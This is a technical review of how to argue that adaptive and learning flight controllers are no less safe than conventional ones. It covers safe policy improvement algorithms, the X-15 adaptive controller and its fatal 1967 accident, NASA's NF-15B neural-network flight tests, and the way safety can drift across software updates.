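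*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents an approach known as SPIBB. The algorithm counts how often each action appears in the records for each state. Where the count is below a threshold, N∧, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. The algorithm can adjust the probabilities of the other actions to improve the policy.

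For example, when a drone meets a building, the baseline might turn left 50% of the time, turn right 30% and climb 20%. If the records contain hundreds of left and right turns but only three climbs, the new policy still climbs 20% of the time. The other 80% of the time, it takes whichever turn has the better estimated return.

In one experiment, a program had to cross a five-by-five grid in which its moves sometimes took it in the wrong direction. The baseline's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated a set of records and trained new policies on it, and repeated this 100,000 times. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced catastrophic policies, even from large sets of records, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the records. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB avoided these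 failures and still came close to the best return with plenty of data.

A neural-network version of SPIBB was also tested on a simulated helicopter, with 300 runs. Ordinary learning performed significantly worse than the baseline on average. SPIBB performed better than the baseline on average, and with a threshold of 8 or more it also improved the worst 10% of runs.

The proof requires much more data than these experiments used. If every action in every state appears at least

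N∧ = [8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)] × ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ)

times, then the policy that looks best on the records meets the guarantee. V is the largest possible return, γ is the discount factor, and |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The grid has 25 states, 4 actions, a largest return of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95. For ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 8.2 million observations of each action in each state. SPIBB's own theorem lets the developer choose a lower threshold, but with a threshold of 20 the shortfall it allows is more than 100, in a task where no return can exceed 1. The evidence that SPIBB works at such thresholds is therefore experimental. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the data requirement by using what engineers know about the structure of the problem.

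Copying the baseline fits the first two subgoals of RC1, which require matching behaviour, but works against the third. Records of flight after severe wing damage are scarce, so SPIBB would copy the conventional controller in the conditions where that controller loses the aircraft.

### Limiting losses while learning

The first two methods learn from existing records. A system that instead learns by trying new actions may do badly while it learns, even if it ends up better than the baseline. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with a fictional company that wants to experiment with its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

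They model this as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it does not know. One option is the default, with a known average reward of μ₀. After every round t, the total expected reward of the options chosen so far must be at least

(1 − α) × μ₀ × t

The budget is the amount by which the total exceeds this floor. Each round of playing the default adds αμ₀ to it. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks the option that could plausibly be the best, then makes a cautiously low estimate of the budget after trying that option. If the estimate is negative, the algorithm plays the default instead.

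In their simulations, the default earns 0.5 on average, one alternative earns 0.6 and three others earn 0.4. With α = 0.1, the floor rises by 0.45 per round. The algorithm initially assumes that an untried alternative might earn nothing, so it needs a budget of 0.45 before it can try one. Each default round adds 0.05, so the algorithm must play the default nine times first.

| After round | Default rounds | Trials of alternatives | Total if every trial earned nothing | Floor |
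|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 45 |

Because rewards are noisy, the algorithm's lower estimate for each alternative would almost always still be zero after so few trials, and it would continue in this pattern for all 100 rounds. If it divided its ten trials evenly among the alternatives, it would earn about 49.5, compared with 50 for the default alone and 60 for the best alternative. This loss is very small, but the algorithm would also learn very little from so few trials. Wu and colleagues found that over much longer periods it did nearly as well as an algorithm with no constraint.

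All ten trials can earn nothing without violating the constraint. If each round were a flight and a crash earned zero, a drone could crash ten times in 100 flights and still satisfy it.

Later researchers have varied the constraint. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends it from single choices to sequences of decisions, and *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the reward the program actually receives instead of the expected reward. In *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), the expected total loss against a fixed baseline may grow only with the logarithm of time. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) has the strictest rule for a single flight, because every round must yield at least 1 − α times the baseline's reward, and good rounds cannot make up for a bad one. The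 program can still explore, because in a linear bandit the rewards of familiar actions help to predict those of similar, untried ones.

### Measuring safety separately

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) observe in *Deep SPI* that most of the proofs concern fixed datasets and problems small enough to list every state in a table. They extend the theory to neural networks that learn while acting, by keeping each new policy close to the current one. Their algorithm matched or exceeded strong existing methods on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. Recent work that measures safety separately from performance is more useful for a safety case.

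The strongest physical experiment, in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), uses a race car. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, has a conservative policy to fall back on and a limit on total cost, where cost measures unsafe events separately from reward. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking that action and then following the conservative policy. If the sum would reach the limit, SOOPER switches to the conservative policy immediately. The prediction comes from several neural networks, and SOOPER raises the predicted cost wherever they disagree.

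The remote-controlled car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, making decisions 60 times a second. Its conservative policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs on the real car, SOOPER roughly doubled the conservative policy's reward and satisfied the cost constraint throughout learning. It also satisfied the constraint on five simulated tasks for which researchers had deliberately trained the conservative policy on the wrong dynamics.

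Five runs are weak evidence for a safety claim. Even if none broke the limit, the probability that a training run would break it could be as high as 45%, with 95% confidence. The proof assumes that the conservative policy is safe under every plausible model of the car. If the simulator were badly wrong, that policy might hit the tyres too.

Other physical experiments start from an ordinary industrial controller. In *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025), the CoLSafe algorithm tuned three stiffness settings on a Franka robot arm, starting from the manufacturer's values. The arm had to follow a path without hitting an obstacle. CoLSafe caused no failures and improved the arm's performance faster than SafeOpt, an earlier method. This is close to RC1's comparison, because the baseline is a real product and only the tuning changes.

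*CHEQ-ing the Box* (2025) combines a learned controller with a conventional one for robotic polishing. An unrestricted learning algorithm mastered the task but failed more than 6,000 times during training, too many for real hardware. CHEQ learned much more safely by starting with small corrections to the conventional controller. By the end of training, though, the learned controller had full control, so the conventional one no longer limited its actions.

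Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that SPIBB guarantees improvement only over a policy that is assumed to be safe, and sets no limit on actual danger. They add a shield, which removes actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state. To build it, they use the records to calculate a range for the probability of each outcome, then judge each action by the worst probabilities in those ranges. Engineers must specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

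The shield was tested on four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs of each experiment. In the largest, a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average run without the shield, whatever the amount of data. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded policies learned from small sets of records avoided the holes but never reached the goal. This is a reasonable way to fail in a safety case because the developer would notice it at once.

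The shield doesn't limit the total risk, because it checks each action without counting the risks already taken. In the maze, it allows an action when the chance of disaster would be below 1% if the program acted as safely as possible afterwards. But the program may take another risky action next. A drone that accepted a 0.5% risk at each of 100 steps would have a 39% chance of disaster, although each step was within the limit.

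Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead limit how much more likely the new policy is than a safe one to take any given action. If the limit is 3 and the safe policy causes harm in 1% of decisions, the new policy can cause harm in at most 3%, because no harmful action becomes more than three times as likely. Their method uses records from the safe policy to choose a limit that keeps the expected rate of violations below a level the user sets. They tested it on medical question answering, the design of biological molecules, and a machine-learning task in which the program chooses its own data.

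This directly links the new system's hazard rate to the baseline's. But a limit of 3 on each of two successive decisions allows a ninefold increase over the pair, so for a flight the limit would have to apply to the whole sequence of decisions. The new policy also cannot take any action that the baseline never takes, because three times zero is zero, so it could not learn a new way to recover from wing damage.

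### Expected reward and hazard rates

Accidents can increase even when a guarantee about return holds. The figures below are for two imaginary delivery drones that earn 1 for each completed delivery and lose a fixed amount for each crash.

| | Baseline | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed | 90% | 92% |
| Crashes | 1 in 100,000 flights | 1 in 10,000 flights |
| Expected return, crash penalty of 100 | 0.899 | 0.910 |
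| Expected return, crash penalty of 1,000 | 0.890 | 0.820 |

With the smaller penalty, the new policy has a higher return than the baseline, although it crashes ten times as often. The larger penalty reverses this result only if the algorithm can learn about crashes from its data, but the baseline would most likely not have crashed at all in 10,000 recorded flights. The guarantee also needs more data when the penalty is larger, because the number of observations in the SPIBB formula rises with the square of the largest return. A penalty ten times as large requires 100 times as much data for the same ζ.

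Discounting adds to the problem, because with a discount factor of 0.95 and ten decisions a second, a crash ten seconds from now counts only 0.6% as much as a crash now.

One reply is to apply the guarantee to harm instead of reward. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) requires the new policy to be at least as safe as the current one, with high probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) limits the expected harmfulness of a language model's answers, and its algorithm returns no model if the data cannot show that a candidate meets the limit.

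This reply works in principle. If a flight gets a penalty of 1 when the drone enters a hazardous state and 0 otherwise, the expected penalty is the probability of a hazard, and ζ is a margin on that probability. The guarantee then has the form that a comparative safety claim needs. But it doesn't reduce the testing required. By the 3/n rule, supporting a limit of one hazard in 100,000 flights still takes about 300,000 hazard-free flights, even if the new policy flies them.

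Developers could count a more common event instead, such as passing within five metres of a building. They would then have to argue that fewer close passes mean fewer collisions. That argument is plausible for a conventional controller, but a learning controller penalised for close passes might almost eliminate them and still occasionally fly into a wall.

### Confidence of 95%

A δ of 0.05 is the chance that the algorithm releases a policy that is worse than it should be, not a failure rate per flight hour. If a bad policy crashes once in 1,000 hours and a good one never crashes, a 5% chance of a bad policy gives an expected rate of one crash in 20,000 hours. The civil aviation limit of one in a billion hours is 50,000 times as strict.

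The developer can increase confidence in the claim by choosing a smaller δ, which requires far fewer additional observations than tightening the claim by choosing a smaller ζ. In the grid example, reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the required number of observations from 8.2 million to about 11.7 million. Reducing ζ from 0.1 to 0.001 would multiply the required number by 10,000.

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, so a developer who quotes a δ of one in a million needs nearly as much confidence that the model of the environment is right. Few engineers could justify that much confidence in a model of wind, traffic and worn machinery.

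### Conditions that differ from the records

All of these guarantees depend on some link between past data and future operation, usually that the environment stays the same. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantee is only approximate if the environment changes. Prinster and colleagues also assume an unchanging environment, so that only the policy differs between past and future. SOOPER updates its model as it learns, but its proof assumes that the car's actual dynamics are fixed.

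For an adaptive flight controller, this assumption fails when adaptation matters most. If a drone loses part of a wing, the same command produces a different movement, and records from undamaged drones are a poor guide to how it will move. The guarantees could therefore support a claim about learning in the normal region, but not about recovery from damage.

The records may also leave out something that affected the old decisions. Suppose remote pilots flew low only when they saw no ice forming, but nobody recorded whether there was ice. Low flight would look safer in the records than it is, and a new policy might choose it in icy weather. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) requires the new policy to beat the baseline even in the worst case that its assumptions about hidden factors allow. The developer still has to judge how strong those factors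 could be.

### Averages over all conditions

Comparing expected returns also allows gains in common conditions to offset losses in rare ones. If storms occur on 1% of flights, a policy that raises the return from 0.90 to 0.92 in calm weather but lowers it from 0.80 to 0.20 in storms improves the average from 0.899 to about 0.913. The policy would pass a test on average return but fail RC1.

These methods are practical partly because they judge a policy by its average performance. Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026) show in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* that finding a policy that beats a baseline can take much less data than finding the best policy, because the algorithm can ignore cases where the choice makes little difference. They define improvement as a higher average over types of people, so an improved policy for assigning a treatment could still harm some of them.

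A developer can set a separate requirement for each group of states. With ten groups and a δ of 0.005 for each, the chance of an error in any of them is still at most 5%. The smaller δ makes the test only slightly harder to pass, but dividing the data makes it much harder, since only about 100 of 10,000 recorded flights would be in storms. The developer could use the new policy in the groups where it passes and keep the baseline in the others, as SPIBB does for individual actions. The test would then have to include flights that cross from one group to another, because a drone that flies faster in calm weather under the new policy might enter a storm at a speed the baseline has never had to recover from.

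## Flight tests of adaptive against conventional controllers

Engineers have flown adaptive controllers on research aircraft since the late 1950s. A few of these aircraft types also flew with a conventional controller, so the two can be compared in real flight. The longest such record comes from the X-15, a rocket-powered aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968.

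### Two controllers on the X-15

A B-52 bomber carried each X-15 to an altitude of about 14 kilometres and released it. The average flight then lasted about 12 minutes. The X-15 could reach Mach 6 and climb above 100 kilometres, where its tail surfaces had almost no air to push against, so it needed small rockets to steer.

Two of the three X-15s had a conventional system with fixed gains to damp unwanted motion. The third had the MH-96, an adaptive controller made by Honeywell. The MH-96 compared how fast the aircraft was turning with how fast the pilot had asked it to turn, and multiplied the difference by a gain to calculate a correction. A circuit raised this gain until the control system began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it enough to keep the oscillation small. This was meant to keep the gain as high as possible in all conditions without having to set it from tables of airspeed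 and altitude.

The MH-96 meets the definition of "adaptive" in the Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 study, because it adjusted its own settings and observed the effect. But it adjusted only one gain for each axis and did not build up knowledge from flight to flight, so its record is limited evidence about neural networks that learn.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) compares pilots' ratings of the adaptive MH-96 and a fixed-gain system in eight phases of flight, from launch to landing. The ratings were similar except in very thin air. The MH-96 kept the damping ratio, which measures how quickly oscillations die out, at about 0.5. The ratio varied with the fixed-gain system but stayed above 0.3, and pilots were equally happy with both. But the MH-96 stopped oscillations sooner during re-entry, before the air became dense enough to make them dangerous.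 One pilot called it "vastly superior" in re-entry and in flight above the atmosphere.

Part of this advantage came from features that do not need adaptation. The MH-96 could hold attitude automatically, and it turned the aircraft at a rate proportional to stick movement. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, point out that a fixed-gain system could include both features. The baseline was therefore weaker than the best conventional controller for the same aircraft, so the ratings overstate what adaptation contributed.

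These results give some support to the first subgoal of RC1, the York comparative claim, because the two systems handled similarly in ordinary flight. They give less support to the third subgoal, which concerns conditions the conventional system cannot handle. On a simulator, engineers changed the X-15's aerodynamics until nobody could fly it without a damping system, and pilots still found it acceptable with the MH-96. But the comparison was with an X-15 that had no damping system, so the fixed-gain system might also have made it acceptable.

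### The loss of the third X-15

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the third X-15 on its 65th flight. One of its wing pods carried an experiment that had flown on an X-15 without trouble, but only at lower altitudes. NASA's (2015) article on the accident explains that the experiment's motor contained a high-voltage part, which arced in the thin air and sent electrical noise into the aircraft's systems. According to the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, this began one minute after launch, at about 27 kilometres.

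The MH-96 contributed to the accident in two ways. First, its gain circuit responded to the noise as it would to an oscillation in the control system, by lowering the gain. This would have mattered little in the atmosphere, because the X-15 flew acceptably even at the minimum gain. But the gain also controlled the automatic steering rockets, which switched on when the average gain reached 90% of the maximum and off when it fell to 60%. The noise therefore left the rockets off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit showed this.

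The aircraft slowly drifted off its heading. Adams switched to manual control of the rockets, but apparently misread an instrument that had two display modes, and turned the aircraft further off its heading. Thompson and Welsh note that the automatic rockets would have resisted this turn if they had been on. At about 73 kilometres the aircraft was flying sideways, and it went into a spin.

The second contribution came during and after the spin. Large commands and fast rotation masked the small oscillations that normally caused the circuit to lower the gain, so the gain rose to its maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 37 kilometres and dived into denser air, where that gain was far too high. The tail surfaces began to swing back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The X-15 used the same surfaces for pitch and roll, so Adams no longer had effective control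 of either. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after this oscillation started, and Adams was killed.

A protective circuit also made things worse by disconnecting the signal that damped yaw about ten seconds into the spin. It was designed to treat a turn rate above 20 degrees per second as a sign of a failed gyroscope. The fault-detection system on American Airlines Flight 903 made the same kind of error 30 years later.

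### How much of the blame belongs to adaptation

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control, but adaptation was not necessarily the only cause. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical noise set off the accident and that the oscillating tail surfaces destroyed the aircraft. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had ended the mission when they first saw signs of trouble. The final oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when switching to manual control, as the procedure required.

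Thompson and Welsh also point to how engineers had fitted the MH-96 to an existing aircraft. The pilot's stick still had a mechanical link to the tail, which let a pilot demand more than the electronics could handle. Faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the fatal oscillation. But Thompson and Welsh do not excuse the adaptive part, because in theory it was supposed to work despite such limitations.

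NASA describes two earlier flights on which the same kind of overload briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, reports that the conventional system also had a persistent oscillation, mainly in roll, during fast flight through dense air. However, its gain was fixed, so it could not rise to its maximum in a spin and stay there during the dive.

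The accident is strong evidence against assuming RC1A1, the York assumption that adaptive features add no risk where the baseline is already safe. The MH-96's designers ran fixed-gain channels alongside the adaptive ones so that the gain could not fall too low to fly the aircraft. They had no equally dependable way to lower the gain as the air became denser. If the gain circuit failed to lower it, the pilot had to notice and reduce it by hand.

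It is less certain whether a conventional X-15 would have survived the same flight. It would have avoided both of the MH-96's errors, but the noise could still have disturbed its instruments, and Adams could still have misread the display. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also describes electrical and instrument failures that affected both the pilot's decisions and the aircraft's motion.

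### A modern adaptive controller on a simulated X-15

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked what a modern adaptive controller might have done in the accident. Their earlier conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), describes how they reconstructed the MH-96 and the aircraft's aerodynamics in simulation.

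They modeled the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. Without the fault, the MH-96 and the new controller flew the mission about equally well. With the fault, the aircraft under the MH-96 drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and spun to the ground. Under the new controller, it completed the mission almost as well as it had without the fault.

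The new controller combines a conventional part, with gains calculated for ten points along the planned flight, and an adaptive correction. The adaptive part compares the aircraft's motion with that of a model of a healthy aircraft, and adjusts the correction to reduce the difference. If a tail surface reaches the end of its travel, the controller calculates how much of the difference is due to this limit and does not adapt to that portion. The MH-96 had no such safeguard. The new design also has a mathematical proof of stability.

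The simulation by Dydek and colleagues does not justify their strong conclusion that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with a modern controller. The fault they chose is quite different from the one Thompson and Welsh describe, in which noise changed the gains and kept the steering rockets off. The simulated aircraft has no steering rockets, and an automatic program replaces the pilot, which rules out a misread display. The model limits how far the tail surfaces can move, but the 2008 paper mentions no limit on how fast they can move, and it was this speed limit that sustained the fatal oscillation.

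The study shows that a newer adaptive controller can handle a severe fault that an older one could not. A comparison with a conventional controller would be more useful for RC1, but the 2008 paper gives no result for the fixed-gain system of the other X-15s, or for the new controller with its adaptive part switched off. If either had completed the mission, the fault would not have been an example of the third subgoal.

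### A frozen tail surface on the NF-15B

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System provides a cleaner comparison, because pilots flew the same aircraft, a heavily modified F-15 fighter called the NF-15B, with adaptation on and off. Its conventional controller used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate the commands that would produce the response the pilot wanted. Three neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, could add corrections to those commands.

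*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests in which software froze the left stabilator, one of the two moving surfaces of the horizontal tail. When the pilot then pulled or pushed the stick, the aircraft rolled more than it pitched. Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Ratings below 4 are in the scale's best level, and a 7 means the pilot cannot do the task adequately with tolerable effort.

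The table gives the ratings for holding a precise position. With no failure and no adaptation, both pilots gave a 2.

| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | A | 5, then 3 on a later date | 3 |
| Normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | A | 3 | 3 |
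| 4 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

If we use Pilot A's later rating, adaptation improved one of the six cases, left two unchanged and made three worse. In the improved case, the aircraft responded faster in pitch, and pitch commands caused about 30% less unwanted roll. Pilot A said it felt more like the undamaged aircraft. In two of Pilot B's cases, though, the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response began to reinforce each other, and the aircraft rocked from side to side.

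The conventional controller coped with the frozen stabilator, so these flights bear on the second subgoal of RC1, which requires the adaptive system to behave the same as the conventional one in abnormal but safe conditions. Pilot B's ratings are evidence that the adaptive system did not meet this subgoal. They also show that adaptation had little room to help, because the project aimed to improve handling by one level on the scale and a rating of 3 is already in the best level.

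Pilot A's two ratings without adaptation show that the order of tests can affect the results. The rating improved from 5 to 3 because the pilot had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, partly by moving the stick diagonally without realising it. If NASA had compared only the first flight without adaptation and a later flight with it, it would have attributed the effect of the pilot's learning to the network.

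### Limits on what the networks could learn

NASA restricted the networks by limiting the size of each learned weight and adding a dead zone, which stopped them from learning from small errors. To set the dead zone, engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with no failures, measured the largest errors and added 20%. The networks would therefore rarely learn on a healthy aircraft. This is sensible support for RC1A1, but the published ratings do not include flights with adaptation on and no failure, which would have tested the first subgoal directly.

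After the failure, one weight in the pitch network grew, which reduced unwanted pitching but distorted the roll response. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes calculated that a larger weight in the roll network would have corrected the distortion. That weight barely changed, because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was rocking. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but it would also have made the network more likely to learn from harmless errors on a healthy aircraft.

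The limits on the size of the weights may also have worsened control of pitch, since one of the pitch weights reached its limit. A developer who tightens these limits to support the first two subgoals can thus weaken the evidence for the third.

Without adaptation, the aircraft responded in almost the same way to all three stabilator positions, but the networks learned different weights on different flights, and Pilot B experienced the rocking in only two of the three cases. How each pilot moved the stick may have affected what the networks learned, so a test with one pilot is weak evidence about another.

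### Making the aircraft less stable

A second series of NF-15B flights tested a different failure. Engineers changed how the aircraft's canards, two small wings ahead of the main wings, responded to the angle of the oncoming air, which made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that, without adaptation, the effective gain of the pitch control loop could have fallen by about 46% at the mildest setting tested before the aircraft became unstable. At the most severe setting, a fall of about 7% would have been enough.

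With the networks on, the aircraft was more stable and matched the desired response more closely. These findings come from flight measurements, not pilots' ratings, because the pilots had not yet completed the formation and tracking tasks used to rate handling. The networks' weights also kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred, so a stability measurement might not hold a minute later. Bosworth thought the system needed further work.

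When Bosworth wrote, the pilots had flown the most severe setting without adaptation, but had flown only up to the second most severe with it. This was a careful way to test a new controller, but it means the conventional controller could still fly the aircraft at every setting on which the adaptive one had flown.

This problem affects nearly all flight tests with people on board. To test the third subgoal directly, a team would have to create conditions in which the conventional controller would lose the aircraft, and no responsible team would do that unless the pilot could escape those conditions. On the NF-15B, software created the failures, so the team could switch them off. That would let pilots go somewhat further than they could with real damage, but the flights so far support the third subgoal only by extrapolation.

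### Adaptive control on an F/A-18

NASA later used an F/A-18 fighter as a testbed for experimental controllers. It carried a copy of the aircraft's production control laws. Engineers compared this copy with the original, back to back in flight, to check that the test equipment had no undesirable effects. The testbed could simulate five combinations of control-surface failures and four levels of wing damage. Its designers chose failures that were challenging but controllable, so these tests also mostly covered conditions in which the aircraft could be saved without adaptation.

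In 2013 NASA used the F/A-18 to test a controller for a rocket, the Space Launch System. The controller has a fixed-gain core and an adaptive part that raises the overall gain when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. It resembles the MH-96, but engineers can analyse the conventional controller first and then check what the adaptive part adds. NASA used some of its analyses for the rocket to look for risk that adaptation might introduce and others to measure its benefit, which is much the same division as in RC1.

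The F/A-18 flew more than 100 trajectories in normal and extreme situations, while separate software made its pitch motion resemble the rocket's. These flights tested whether the adaptive software worked on a real vehicle with real sensors. They could show how a rocket would respond only to the extent that the imitation was accurate.

NASA also supports the case for adaptation with a review of launches between 1990 and 2002. According to the review, better guidance and control technology might have reduced the effects of more than 40% of the failures that began with some other malfunction. But that figure covers advanced guidance, navigation and control in general, not just adaptive control. To support the third subgoal of RC1, NASA would need to know how many of those vehicles a well-designed conventional controller could have saved.

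### Rare losses and small numbers of flights

The third X-15, which had the adaptive controller, had one fatal accident in 65 flights, and the other two aircraft had none in 134. This is weak evidence against the adaptive controller, because if every flight had been equally dangerous, a single fatal accident would still have had about a one-in-three chance of happening to the third aircraft. The missions also differed, and the third aircraft made the highest flight of the programme. The 95% confidence interval for its fatal accident rate is about 0.04% to 8.3% of flights.

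Before the accident, the flight record was just as weak a piece of evidence for safety. By the 3/n rule, 64 flights without a fatal accident are consistent with a loss rate of almost 5% per flight. The flights lasted 12 minutes each, or about 13 hours in total. Jeb Orr, an engineer who took part in NASA's later review, said that after several years of flying, people had come to see the X-15 more as an operational aircraft than an experimental one.

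The flights were more useful for showing how the controller could fail. Thompson and Welsh found that the gain was usually some way from its intended value, and the aircraft had briefly lost roll control without crashing. Each finding was a reason to doubt that the gain circuit would work in every condition, and neither required a large sample. A developer should therefore report such events in the safety case as well as accidents, even when the pilot recovers easily.

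Test pilots' results may also mislead us about how ordinary pilots would cope. Pilot A needed practice to fly the NF-15B well with a frozen stabilator, and an airline pilot would probably face such a failure without any practice. Adaptation might therefore help an airline pilot more than the later ratings suggest, but that pilot might also have more trouble with an unexpected oscillation in roll.

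Experience in service could eventually provide a larger number of flights. Thompson and Welsh mentioned in 1970 that some operational aircraft already had adaptive flight control, and questioned whether those aircraft needed it. Civil aviation has the most flights, but Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it had not used adaptive systems.

Mathematical analysis can find some failures that flight tests and simulations miss. In its review of the X-15 accident, NASA used describing functions to explain the motion of the tail surfaces that prevented Adams from recovering. Describing functions approximate how a component such as a speed-limited actuator responds to oscillations of different sizes, so engineers can predict when an oscillation will sustain itself. The method was available when the X-15 was flying. Orr thought that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed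 the tail surfaces' motion.

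## Changes in service: drift, updated safety cases and regulators' rules

The neural networks on the NF-15B learned different weights on different flights, so each comparison with the conventional controller applied only to the networks as they were on that flight. An adaptive system in service has the same problem throughout its years of operation.

One successful comparison covers later versions only if the developer has another reason to trust them, such as a proof that holds for every value the controller may learn. Otherwise, engineers must repeat the comparison as the system changes, and decide what to compare each new version with.

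### Small losses that add up

The easiest baseline for an update is the version already in service, because engineers have recent data on it. But if each version only has to perform within a set margin of the last, small losses can accumulate. Suppose the conventional controller lands hard on 2% of landings, and the non-inferiority margin is one percentage point. The table shows the worst adaptive controller that could pass after each update, if the tests measured performance perfectly.

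| Updates | Hard landings, each version compared with the last | Hard landings, each version compared with the conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 7% | 3% |
| 10 | 12% | 3% |
| 20 | 22% | 3% |

If each update is compared only with the previous version, after 20 updates the drone could land hard 11 times as often as with the conventional controller, even though every update stayed within the margin. If each update is instead compared with the conventional controller, the first can use up the whole margin, but the other 19 then can't increase the rate of hard landings any further.

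A margin expressed as a ratio only slows the decline. If each version may fail 1% more often than the last, the failure rate could rise by 22% over 20 updates (1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22) and double over 70. A controller that updated itself once a minute could therefore double its failure rate in 70 minutes.

Even with a fixed baseline, the chance of accepting at least one unsafe update grows as more unsafe updates are tested. If 20 updates are all slightly too dangerous and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

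The fixed baseline should also be a controller, not a past accident rate. Suppose an operator lost one conventional drone per 100,000 flights on its old routes, and would lose three on the windier routes it now flies. If it loses two adaptive drones per 100,000 flights on the new routes, the adaptive controller is safer than the conventional one, even though its accident rate is double the old one. On calmer routes, comparison with the old rate could hide a decline in safety. Engineers therefore need to keep a working copy of the conventional controller and test it, probably in simulation, in the conditions the adaptive one now faces.

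### Bio-creep in medical software

Statisticians call this kind of decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug can be judged "no worse" than the last while the drugs become steadily less effective. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied whether the same could happen to diagnostic software. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. It had proposed letting companies update their software under a procedure agreed in advance, but had not specified how that procedure should test the updates.

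The simulated software classifies patients as having a disease or not. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that it classifies correctly, and specificity is the same share for patients without it. A new version is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than five percentage points and at least one improves.

A company can get round this rule without meaning to, through updates that each pass but together lower both measures. Suppose sensitivity and specificity both start at 80%. The first update lowers sensitivity to 77.5% and raises specificity to 81.25%, so it passes. The second raises sensitivity to 78.75% and lowers specificity to the same figure, so it passes too.

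Feng and colleagues compared six policies for approving updates and ran each simulation 50 times. Two of the policies, BAC and BABR, compare a candidate with every version approved so far. BAC also keeps the expected number of bad approvals in a window of 15 rounds to at most 0.2. It does this with an error budget. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test has left the window. BABR works similarly but gains extra budget whenever a new version proves better than the previous best.

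In one simulation, the company's proposals gradually got worse as it traded one measure against the other, as in the example. In another, they improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the results for sensitivity, and those for specificity were almost the same.

| Policy | Compares each new version with | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: average sensitivity |
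|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing, as it approves no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing, as it approves every update | Became useless | 76.2% |
| Reset | The last approved version | 71.5% | 79.1% |
| Baseline | The original version | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| BAC | Every approved version | 77.8% | 78.7% |
| BABR | Every approved version | 77.7% | 78.7% |

In the steady decline, Reset lost about seven points, more than the margin. Every policy that kept a link to the original version stayed within about one point of it.

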